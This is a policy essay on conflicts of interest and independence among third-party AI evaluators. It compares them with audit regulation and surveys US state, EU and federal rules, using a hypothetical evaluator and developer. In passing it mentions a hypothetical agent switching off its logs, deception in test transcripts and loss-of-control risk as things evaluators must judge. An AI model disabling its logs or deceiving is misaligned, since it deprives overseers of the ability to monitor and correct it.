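Lastly, the report should disclose the recusal. A useful note would give the person's role, the kind of tie, the date they stepped aside and the work they had done by then, but it wouldn't need to identify their partner. METR's conflict policy, in the passage Bak-Coleman quotes, already has METR write down the full details of staff conflicts and how those staff contributed, to imagine how a reader would react. Publishing a shorter version of that record would let readers judge the conflicts themselves.

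### When the conflicted person steps aside too late

If the head of testing withdraws after writing the 400 tasks and defining what counts as disabling the logs, the tasks may already reflect the decisions most favourable to Quillon, even though the people who score the results will have no tie to Quillon. Fenwick would need someone else to review the evaluation plan from the beginning and change it if necessary.

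Recusal also fails if the head of testing leaves the project but still decides the testers' pay and promotions. The testers know who their boss lives with, and that can influence them without any instruction. American audit rules cover supervisors as well as the audit team. An audit firm is not independent if anyone in either group, or their spouse, equivalent partner or dependant, owns shares in the client. Fenwick could follow this principle by having a board member supervise the project instead of the head of testing.

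Recusing researchers doesn't help when the organisation itself has the conflict, because any replacement has the same employer. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in April 2025. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still owns a stake, Goodfire's staff might be tempted to judge OpenAI harshly or Anthropic leniently. Goodfire could disclose the stake, arrange for someone else to buy it, or decline the work.

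### What the rules for AI evaluators cover

AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for third-party evaluations. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the standard dates from December 4, 2025, and Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. AEF-1's recusal clause concerns shares held by evaluation staff and their close family, meaning a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant.

This covers the same relatives whose shares count against an American auditor, so it is a reasonable place to start, but it leaves out the sister in Bak-Coleman's story. For more serious ties, American audit rules also cover parents and siblings. A sister who owned a few shares in the client would not affect the auditor's independence, but one who owned more than 5% of it or was its chief executive would. AEF-1 could copy that rule.

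AEF-1 has a larger gap on jobs. Its checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman gives three examples of ties that this question misses:

- One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job.
- A researcher who had advised OpenAI on persuasion risks, and contributed to the safety documentation for its GPT-4o model, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
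- A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the old job.

None of this shows that anyone slanted a finding, and METR itself disclosed the job talks, which is how Bak-Coleman knew of them. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts in general, which a conscientious evaluator could take to include a past job or a job offer. But people are more likely to mention a tie if they are asked about it specifically. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

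Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Taken literally, the operational condition would rule out embedded evaluation, because METR's team works in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, with models that nobody else can supply. Anthropic presumably means that an evaluator should be able to keep operating without the company. METR probably meets that test financially because it receives donations, even though it accepts free tokens.

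The EU is stricter about current jobs. Its scientific panel of independent experts advises on general-purpose AI under the AI Act. Members can't work for any provider of AI systems or models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that could reasonably seem to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close family, and keep the declaration up to date. The Act makes these declarations public. The employment ban covers the time of application and the term of office, so a researcher could apply days after leaving an AI company. The researcher would then have to declare the old job, and the Commission would have to judge how much it mattered.

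### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period is a required gap between working for a company and evaluating it, whichever comes first. American audit rules treat the two cases differently.

| | Past job at the company | Current job there | Next job there |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 checklist | No specific question | Evaluator must disclose it | No specific question |
| EU scientific panel | Expert declares it if relevant | Not allowed | Not allowed until the term ends |
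| US auditors | Can't audit the years in which they worked there | Not allowed | If they take a top financial post, their old firm normally can't audit the company for a year |

The last rule dates from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Arthur Andersen, so Andersen's auditors were checking a former colleague's work and could see that a good relationship with the client might lead to a job there. The American accounting profession's code also requires an auditor who discusses a job with a client to tell their firm and leave the audit until the talks end or they turn the job down. That rule would have required the METR evaluator to leave the Anthropic assessment while the talks lasted.

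AI evaluators could adopt the rule on job talks immediately. The one-year ban would be riskier because it applies to the audit firm. If Fenwick had to stop evaluating Quillon whenever Quillon hired one of its senior testers, Quillon could get rid of a strict evaluator with one generous job offer. A large audit firm can probably survive losing a client, and the client still has to find another auditor, whereas Quillon might not have to replace Fenwick.

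A ban on the individual would avoid this, but it may be impossible to impose by contract. California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and METR all have their main offices, voids most agreements that stop people from taking a new job, so a law would probably have to set the period. The period would also have to be fairly short, or evaluators would struggle to recruit. Someone who leaves Quillon and waits four years before evaluating it may have few friends left there, but will also have missed about 24 models if Quillon releases one every two months.

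### Whether rotation improves audits

Friendships that form during the work need a different remedy, and financial regulators mostly use rotation. In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's audit and the partner who reviews it must both step down after five years and stay off that audit for another five. Their firm can keep the client indefinitely, whereas EU law requires the firm to leave too, normally after ten years.

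The most encouraging evidence for mandatory partner rotation comes from China. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found that auditors made companies correct their draft accounts more often in the outgoing partner's last year and in the incoming partner's first year. New partners presumably noticed problems their predecessors had stopped seeing. Outgoing partners may have been more careful because they knew a successor would soon read their files.

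American studies have found less benefit from changing audit partners. *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017) found that companies discovered and announced more errors in their past accounts after a change of partner, but found no sign that new errors became rarer. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used data from the PCAOB and found no decline in audit quality as partners stayed longer, and little evidence that a new partner's fresh look helped.

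Replacing the whole audit firm may lower audit quality at first. Italy has long required listed companies to change audit firms after nine years. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that audits there were worse in the first three years after a change than in later years.

Rotation therefore seems to bring a modest benefit at best, and some of it may come from the handover. AI evaluators would need to rotate much more often, since a five-year term would cover about 30 releases from one developer. They could limit the loss of knowledge by replacing a few people at a time. If Fenwick kept six people at Quillon and replaced two of them every four months, nobody would stay for more than a year, and four of the six would always have at least four months' experience. The two newcomers could start by checking a sample of their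 predecessors' judgements, as in the part of the Chinese system that seems to have worked.

### The dispute over METR

Critics have questioned METR's personal ties more than those of any other AI evaluator. METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff.

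In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) praises METR's candour but argues that the statement understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally count as conflicted, and the accountant's managers should not have such a history with the client's managers either. Gyges concludes that METR would probably have to recuse itself from work on Anthropic under the rules for auditors.

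Gyges also traces a less direct connection through Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy funded the organisation that METR grew out of, and several prominent METR employees have held senior roles at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Fortune (2025) reported that he had joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's protocols for managing risks from its models.

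*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) also reports a tie to OpenAI. A lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended, which addresses the most serious concern, that he held the seat during the investigation. Because a possible future post is also a tie, a full declaration would also include when talks about the board seat began.

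Gyges is right that audit regulators take friendship seriously. In 2016 Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle SEC charges over its auditors' personal relationships with clients. One partner had become close friends with a client's finance chief, and another had a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer. The SEC suspended both partners from auditing listed companies. Gyges also says that someone who passed off an auditor with similar ties as independent would go to prison, but nobody went to prison in these cases.

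The comparison doesn't quite support Gyges's conclusion either. An audit firm need not drop a client because some of its staff have friends there. The rules mainly cover the audit team, its supervisors and a few other people at the firm. Under similar rules, METR staff with strong ties to Anthropic could not work on Anthropic evaluations, and leaders with such ties would have to let someone else supervise them. METR as a whole would have to withdraw only if its leadership could not be separated from the work or if too few people were left to do it.

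The second possibility is realistic. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, and EconoTimes reported that six of them were working at Anthropic in October. Readers can't tell how many suitable people remain from the statement that "some" staff have strong ties. METR could give the number without naming anyone. The connection through Karnofsky is weaker evidence of bias, because it shows that the two organisations share a history but not that anyone involved can influence METR's findings now.

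AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluate models. An outsider with no knowledge of how Anthropic's systems work, for example, would probably have missed the monitoring flaw that a METR researcher found in March. Scarce expertise is a reason to use people with ties, but it doesn't mean they should be in charge. A former Anthropic employee could tell METR which logs to request and explain what they record. Someone without such ties could then draw the conclusions, much as the heart associations let conflicted experts speak but not vote.

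### Shared beliefs

Curi reports that critics have also singled out some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism. Bak-Coleman found that some names recur across the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. For example, one METR board member was previously a founding advisor at Transluce. People who share employers, funders and friends may well come to share opinions about AI, and those opinions can bias their judgement as much as money can.

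A critic who alleges ideological bias should meet the same standard as for any other tie. Besides showing that an evaluator belongs to a movement, the critic should explain which way the evaluator's beliefs would push a particular finding and look for signs that they did.

It is often unclear which way an evaluator's beliefs will bias their findings. An evaluator who expects an AI catastrophe may see deception in an ambiguous transcript. One who thinks Anthropic is the most responsible developer may go easy on Anthropic and be harder on OpenAI. People familiar with effective altruism have raised this second worry because some of its supporters own large stakes in Anthropic and may give the proceeds to causes the movement favours. The opposite beliefs deserve the same suspicion, since an evaluator who considers catastrophic risk to be hype, or a consultant who thinks businesses should adopt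 AI faster, may dismiss the ambiguous transcript as a glitch.

An evaluator's beliefs have the most influence where the evidence is thin. Cotra calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Two evaluators with different views could easily disagree about that, but they would have much less room to disagree about whether Quillon's agent had switched off its logs.

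Recusal does not work for views on AI, because everyone competent to evaluate it has them. In a similar debate in medical research, Bero and Grundy (2016) warn in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* that treating every interest as a conflict makes the rules for managing real conflicts less clear. Their warning applies to AI evaluation too. If a report gives a researcher's views on AI the same prominence as their shares in the developer, readers may stop paying attention to either.

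Evaluators could test for some kinds of ideological bias directly. Fenwick could remove identifying details from a set of transcripts, then tell a random half of its graders that the transcripts came from Quillon and the other half that they came from a rival. If the first group saw less deception, Quillon's name would be affecting their judgement. The test would not detect a general tendency towards alarm or reassurance, because that would affect both groups equally.

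### Mixed teams and outside review

A general tendency is easier to offset with people who lean the other way. Suppose five evaluators each estimate the chance that a model is dangerous, with a typical random error of ten percentage points, and all share an outlook that makes their estimates ten points too low. Averaging reduces the random error to 10 ÷ √5, or about 4.5 points, but leaves the average ten points too low. The team would also look united. If two of the five leaned ten points too high instead, the average would be only two points too low.

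In practice nobody knows the size of these leanings, so a team should not just settle on the midpoint between its members' views. Publishing the disagreement and the reasons for it would be more useful. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks developers to allow this, including when evaluators disagree with the company's own employees. A developer with the power to approve the team's staff could easily prevent such disagreement. Quillon rejected the one researcher who had criticised it in public, and a few more rejections like that could leave a team that agreed with it.

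Gyges wants METR to hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. Accountants could check whether staff had declared their ties and whether METR had applied its recusal rules consistently, but they probably couldn't tell whether METR had judged a model correctly.

Other AI specialists could at least partly check the work of evaluators who have personal ties to a developer. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. If a second team can repeat a test and get the same result, it matters much less whether the first team had friends at the company. For a judgement about catastrophic risk, a second panel could read the same unredacted evidence and record its own view before seeing METR's. The panel would need the developer's permission, unless a law gave it the right to read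 that evidence.

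## Which rules bind AI evaluators and who enforces them

Quillon could agree to every safeguard described so far and drop them all from its next contract, unless a law required it to keep them. Four US states passed laws about AI evaluators in 2026, but none is due to bind an evaluator before October 2027. The rules already in force are European, apart from a New York City law on hiring software.

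### What the adopted rules require

| Rule | Who is covered | Ties barred | Developer control barred | What must be kept or published | Enforcer and start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City hiring-algorithm law | Employers that screen candidates with software, and their auditors | Work on the software; a job with, or financial interest in, the employer or vendor during the audit | No specific rule | Employer publishes a summary of the results | City consumer agency; July 2023 |
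| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models with revenue over $500 million | A financial interest either way; result-based pay | Withholding material the auditor reasonably needs | Developer publishes a redacted report within 30 days and keeps the full one | Attorney general; January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that apply to become IVOs | Result-based pay; operational or management dependence | Control over conclusions and recommendations | IVO reports yearly on its methods and changes in funding | Government Operations Agency; criteria due by January 2028 |
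| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI controls needed to comply with state law | Interests likely to impair independence; self-review; some past jobs; job talks during the audit | No specific rule, but the report must list gaps in access | Auditor keeps its evidence for 10 years | Government Operations Agency; January 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Up to five approved verifiers | Left to each verifier's own policies | Left to each verifier's own policies | Verifier reports yearly to the attorney general | Consumer protection department; October 2027 to March 2031 |
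| EU Code of Practice | AI developers that sign it | Financial, operational or management dependence | Control over conclusions; retaliation for testing or publishing in good faith | Developer gives the AI Office any available outside reports | European Commission; August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large online platforms and search engines | Related non-audit work within a year of the audit; more than 10 years as auditor; result-based pay | Hampering or unduly influencing the audit | Platform publishes the report, with redactions | European Commission; August 2023 |

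Illinois is the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Each developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially followed it and met the law's other requirements. The auditor checks compliance, which is narrower than safety, so it might have little to report about a developer that perfectly followed a weak framework.

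The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, but it doesn't define a financial interest. Shares surely count and an ordinary audit fee doesn't, but Accenture's work helping clients adopt Claude might or might not. The Act has no rule on past jobs, job offers or family. The auditor only has to list its staff's conflicts of interest in the report, so those ties remain disclosed influence.

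The auditor may see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can restrict note-taking and copying, and can require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. Fenwick might therefore see all of Quillon's evidence without being able to keep notes or copies. These restrictions may well conflict with the Act's requirement that auditors follow generally accepted auditing standards, which normally require a file that someone else can check.

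Quillon would make the redactions itself. It could remove only what it had to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law, and it would have to describe and justify what it removed. It would struggle to justify removing a paragraph about struck-out tasks on those grounds. However, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy, and the redactions can stay even if either office asks to see the report, so no regulator is certain to read all of it.

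Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments on auditors' qualifications and protecting proprietary information addressed concerns from Anthropic and others. Lawmakers also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028.

Under the Act, only the developer can be fined. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and $3 million for later ones. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

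California's AB 1405 puts the duties on the auditor instead. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering with the state. The law bans auditors from reviewing their own work. It also bans them from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. This second ban disqualifies only that person, not the whole audit firm. Earlier versions of the bill, collected in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would also have stopped auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bans job talks only during the audit, so an auditor can apply to the company as soon as the audit ends.

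AB 1405 has two large gaps. It covers only audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, which probably leaves out METR's assessment of Anthropic's research and Fenwick's test of Quillon's agent. It also treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's standards, and complaints about them go to the California Board of Accountancy. Those standards are demanding, but the board has no particular expertise in AI.

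SB 813 comes closest to banning control. An IVO must be free from the assessed company's control "in reaching conclusions or making recommendations", and the state can suspend an IVO whose conflicts of interest impair its independence. This wording would probably stop Quillon from striking out Fenwick's tasks. It would less clearly stop Quillon from limiting the test to nine days, because Fenwick would still reach its own conclusion about what it had seen. Read literally, the condition on operational dependence would also exclude embedded evaluators, as Anthropic's own criteria would.

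No developer has to hire an IVO under SB 813. Earlier versions, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gave developers a strong reason to hire one, because a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. Dropping the presumption was probably wise, since the presumption would have let a lenient evaluator sell legal protection, but fewer developers will hire an IVO without it. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs, as the source of the bill.

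Connecticut kept a smaller legal reward for verification in HB 5222, which FastDemocracy (2026) lists as Public Act 26-100. According to the Connecticut OLR's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026), a developer can use a verification as evidence when someone sues over an injury or damage caused by its model, but not against the attorney general or a state agency. It can't use the verification at all if it misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction. Unusually, each verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk. A prospective verifier that expected developers to shop around would have a reason to propose a lenient definition, which the state would have to catch.

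Virginia has so far only ordered a study. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects the study to lead to a licensing bill in early 2027. The coalition has an interest in the subject because it advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California bills.

The European rules deal more directly with what a developer can do to an evaluator. Companies that sign the EU Code must have independent external evaluators assess a model for systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, they must give some evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not take legal or technical action against evaluators who test and publish responsibly, and can normally ask them to delay publishing a finding for at most 30 business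 days. No American rule in the table protects publication in this way. The Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. A company that does not sign must show the Commission by other means that it complies with the AI Act, which carries fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

The Digital Services Act has the most precise independence test. An audit firm must not have sold the platform non-audit services related to the subject of the audit in the year before it, and must promise not to sell any in the year after. A similar rule for AI would stop an evaluator from helping Quillon design a safeguard in spring and then assessing it that autumn. It would also keep Quillon from rewarding a favorable report with a related consulting contract in the following year. Under the Act, however, the platform still chooses and pays its auditor.

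### Proposals before Congress

| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act | House bill introduced on July 23, 2026; not law | Confidential draft, leaked in October 2026; Anthropic promised to reword part of it |
| Who would need a licensed evaluator | Large frontier developers | Very large frontier developers, roughly five companies | Nobody |
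| Who would grant licences | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | Nobody |
| Effect on state law | Would restrict state laws on model development for three years | Would block new state duties on auditing | Would override some state laws |

FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the Great American AI Act as one of the first bipartisan attempts in Congress to combine safety rules for frontier models with limits on state AI laws. The draft would let CAISI revoke an IVO's licence for "material failures of independence", according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office.

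The FRONTIER Act divides developers by size. Large ones would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own framework, much as in Illinois. Very large ones, which *Congress moves at tech pace* puts at roughly five companies, would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether their precautions are good enough. This second review covers companies that faithfully follow a weak plan, a problem the Illinois auditor can do little about.

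The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry as a whole, not only of its client. The IVO would have to report its sources of funding and audit the ties of its own staff and leaders. No enacted US rule goes this far, and it is hard to see how an IVO that depended on fees from five companies could comply.

The bill would also require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to have acceptable protection against catastrophe. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer had failed to make it. The threat of revocation would counter the temptation to please the client, but it might also lead an IVO to list every weakness it could think of, leaving readers to guess which ones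 it took seriously.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, an IVO could see unredacted records at any time. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. An approval right would then give Quillon little control, because the Secretary, the evaluator's most important reader, would already have the finding.

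*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes how little the bill does to establish the office that would run all this. The bill's definitions mention an Under Secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary, and that official would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The bill would also limit what states can do, and Trahan's summary names the Illinois law as one of the targets, so Congress could displace the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

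Anthropic's draft is weaker on evaluators. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Before the leak, Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compared earlier proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic with the Great American AI Act. It ranked OpenAI's lowest on separating builders from testers because developers would hire their own auditors instead of using government-licensed ones, a defect that Anthropic's October draft shares.

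Another Senate bill, the VET AI Act, would place the burden of proving independence on the evaluator. Under its definition, as reproduced by Congress.wiki, an outside assessor must have no common ownership with the developer and must be able to "demonstrate financial independence" from it.

### Voluntary standards

Until the laws take effect, evaluators can adopt voluntary standards such as AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Evaluators can publish a completed AEF-1 checklist with a report, as METR has done. They fill it in themselves, so an omission, such as the OpenAI job missing from METR's checklist, can go unnoticed.

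AVERI's proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), describes four AI Assurance Levels based on how much an audit can prove. The first is a short audit of particular systems that relies heavily on information from the company. The fourth is continuous checking thorough enough to catch a company trying to deceive its auditors. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

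Labels like these could help readers more than a list of ties, because they indicate how far the auditor had to take the company's word. But they would help only if someone other than the auditor could check them, because an auditor who wanted more work would be tempted to call a shallow audit deep.

ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Certifiers must control threats to their impartiality and can't use staff who advised the client on its management system in the previous two years. An outside accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, can inspect a certifier's files, watch it conduct an audit and withdraw its accreditation.

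The certificate covers the company's management system, but someone who sees it on a website could easily think it covers the company's models. Certifying a management system can miss serious problems with the product. TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker, for years while the company secretly filled implants with industrial silicone. The certifier reviewed procedures and records, and PIP hid the evidence when inspectors came.

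### Checking the evaluators

A licence shows that an evaluator met the conditions when it applied. Someone has to check what it does afterwards, and declarations by its own staff are a poor substitute. In the late 1990s, the SEC made the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers investigate breaches of the independence rules, including partners' and employees' shareholdings in audit clients. The investigation found more than 8,000 violations, and nearly half of the partners admitted to at least one. Investigators then checked a random sample of partners and found that more than three-quarters had failed to report something, even though they knew an investigation was under way. Many of these holdings may have been too small to affect an audit.

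American auditors now face regular inspections as well. The PCAOB annually inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients, and inspects most others at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's completed audits, read the files and question the team. In 2024, they found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% the year before. For the four largest US firms, the figure fell from 26% to 20%.

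These figures make audits look somewhat worse than they are, because inspectors mostly choose difficult audits, and too little evidence in an audit file doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. The figures are still sobering for a profession with exams, licences and two decades of inspections. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for AI evaluators, because nobody routinely inspects their work.

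Inspections seem to improve audits. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors were in countries that refused inspections. Companies whose auditors could be inspected received more warnings that they might fail, reported more weaknesses in their controls and showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The countries differed in other ways too, but the comparison fits the idea that auditors take more care when their work may be inspected.

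An inspector of AI evaluators could do something similar. At Fenwick, the inspector might compare the first evaluation plan with the final one and Fenwick's draft with the published version, find out who chose the forty transcripts, and check staff declarations against brokerage records. These checks would reveal control as well as ties, but only if Fenwick had kept a file. If a developer used its powers under the Illinois law to stop its auditor from keeping copies, the inspector might have very little to examine.

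The people who inspect AI evaluators also need rules. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly by hiring PCAOB staff, and revised some of its files before the inspectors arrived. It paid $50 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges over this and cheating in training exams. AI experts are scarce, so evaluation firms would have an obvious reason to recruit their inspectors.

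#### Complaints

New York City largely relied on complaints to enforce its law on hiring software, which can save a regulator money but worked poorly. The city's consumer agency received two complaints in the law's first two years, according to a December 2025 audit by New York State's comptroller. The agency had looked at 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. Earlier, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found bias audits on the websites of only 18. Some of the others may not have used software the law covers, but an outsider couldn't tell.

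Few people complained, because a rejected candidate rarely knows that software was involved. The public knows even less about how an evaluator treated a frontier model. Complaints would have to come from people inside the developer or the evaluator, so those people need protection. Illinois protects developers' employees who work on serious safety risks. California's AB 1405 protects auditors' employees who report their employer's violations. A Fenwick tester who saw a supervisor soften a finding in a covered audit would be better protected in California than in Illinois.

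#### Loss of status

The earlier example put the cost of one unfavourable report to Fenwick at $240,000 in lost future work. Suppose inspectors review one in five of its evaluations and recognise a softened report half the time. Fenwick then has a 10% chance of being caught, so a fine would have to exceed

$240,000 ÷ 0.1 = $2.4 million

to remove the temptation. That is more than Fenwick's annual income of $1.5 million. Losing its licence would be a stronger threat. If Fenwick makes a 20% profit on all its work, as it does on Quillon's contract, it would lose $300,000 a year, or $3 million over ten years. A 10% chance of losing that much costs it $300,000, which outweighs the $240,000. If inspectors reviewed only one evaluation in ten, the expected loss would drop to $150,000 and Fenwick would again gain by softening the report.

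Evaluators must also believe that the regulator would withdraw a licence. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, only four big accounting firms remained. When KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors agreed not to put the firm on trial in return for $456 million and reforms. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of reducing four firms to three. AI regulators could face this problem from the start if only two or three evaluators can test for a particular danger. Regulators could suspend an evaluator from one kind of work, or bar the people responsible, without closing it down.

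AB 1405 gives an auditor notice of a problem and a chance to correct it before removal from the register. This is fair for an honest mistake, but an auditor that secretly let a client rewrite its findings could presumably stay on the register by promising to stop.

#### Liability

Investors can sometimes sue a company's auditor when they lose money on false accounts. People injured by an AI model would find it harder to sue the evaluator, because they have no contract with it and would need to show that a better report would have prevented the harm. The Illinois law does not create a private right to sue.

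Courts have occasionally held a certifier responsible. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent over the PIP implants, although German courts had rejected similar claims. Other AI evaluators would certainly notice a comparable judgment against one of them. But it might also bankrupt a nonprofit like Fenwick without compensating many victims, and lead other small evaluators to avoid the riskiest tests. Liability would work better if it covered only reckless or dishonest work and inspectors dealt with honest mistakes.

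### Objections to licensing

The companies that can best afford a licence are not necessarily the best evaluators. If meeting the conditions cost $200,000 a year, that would be 13% of Fenwick's income and about 0.0003% of Accenture's. Credit ratings are a cautionary example. In 1975, the SEC began officially recognising certain rating agencies, and many investment rules came to depend on their ratings. Newcomers found recognition very hard to get, and by 2000 mergers had left only three recognised agencies. Congress opened up the process in 2006, but the same three still issue well over 90% of ratings.

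The departure of small firms isn't always harmful, however. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors left the American market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced inspections. Those that left had worse records on average than those that stayed, and their former clients' new auditors were more willing to warn that a company might fail. Some of the most expert AI evaluators are small organisations, so regulators would have less reason to welcome their departure. Regulators could keep specialists in the market by licensing them for a single risk, such as biology, and scaling fees to income. The FRONTIER Act would let IVOs subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for it, which would let Fenwick enter the market, though as a supplier to larger competitors.

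Fathom leaves open whether there should be one independent verification organization (IVO) or a competitive market of them. A single IVO could not lose work to a more lenient rival, but it would be hard to tell if it became lenient itself. FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues for licensed private evaluators because they have more expertise and capacity than the government and an incentive to compete. That incentive is useful only if they compete on quality rather than for the developer's favour.

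A second worry is that the industry will capture the regulator. California must set up working groups to help write its IVO criteria, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know things about the systems that the state needs to learn, but they will also be advising on how strict their employers' examiners should be. California could limit their role to technical questions and publish the advice it receives. In Washington, the danger may come from politics as much as from industry, because a Commerce Secretary who wanted American companies to move faster could appoint an Under Secretary who licensed undemanding evaluators.

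The FRONTIER Act addresses the risk of capture with a yearly report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, on how independent the IVOs are. The report would help expose capture, but Congress would still have to act on it. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that having no independent verification is worse, because companies would then evaluate themselves. That is a fair reply to people who would rather have no system at all, but it doesn't show that a captured licensing office would be better than the present mix of evaluators, some of whom are funded by donations and so can be blunt.

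Businesses also object that licensing has come too early. At a hearing on AB 1405 summarised by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature", saying there were no objective standards for judging an AI auditor's quality. Independent experts share part of this concern. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment in principle but warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain notoriously difficult to build. A state that licensed evaluators for using today's methods could therefore protect bad methods.

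The objection is strong against licences that certify an evaluator's methods, but weak against rules on its independence. Regulators don't need a mature science of AI testing to ban result-based pay, make evaluators keep their files, or stop developers from deleting findings. They could introduce those rules now and leave methods open to revision. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by treating obsolete methods as a reason to revoke a licence, which at least gives evaluators a reason to keep their methods current.

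Some companies think audits are too great a burden. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the Great American AI Act's "aggressive auditing regime". Audits do burden developers, especially if each state and the EU demand a separate one for the same model. SB 813 tells California to accept audits done for similar rules elsewhere where practicable, and Connecticut will study recognising other states' verifiers. Shared recognition would spare developers some repeated work, but they would then look for the least demanding place to get verified. States could prevent this by recognising one another's evaluators only if they also shared inspection results and complaints.
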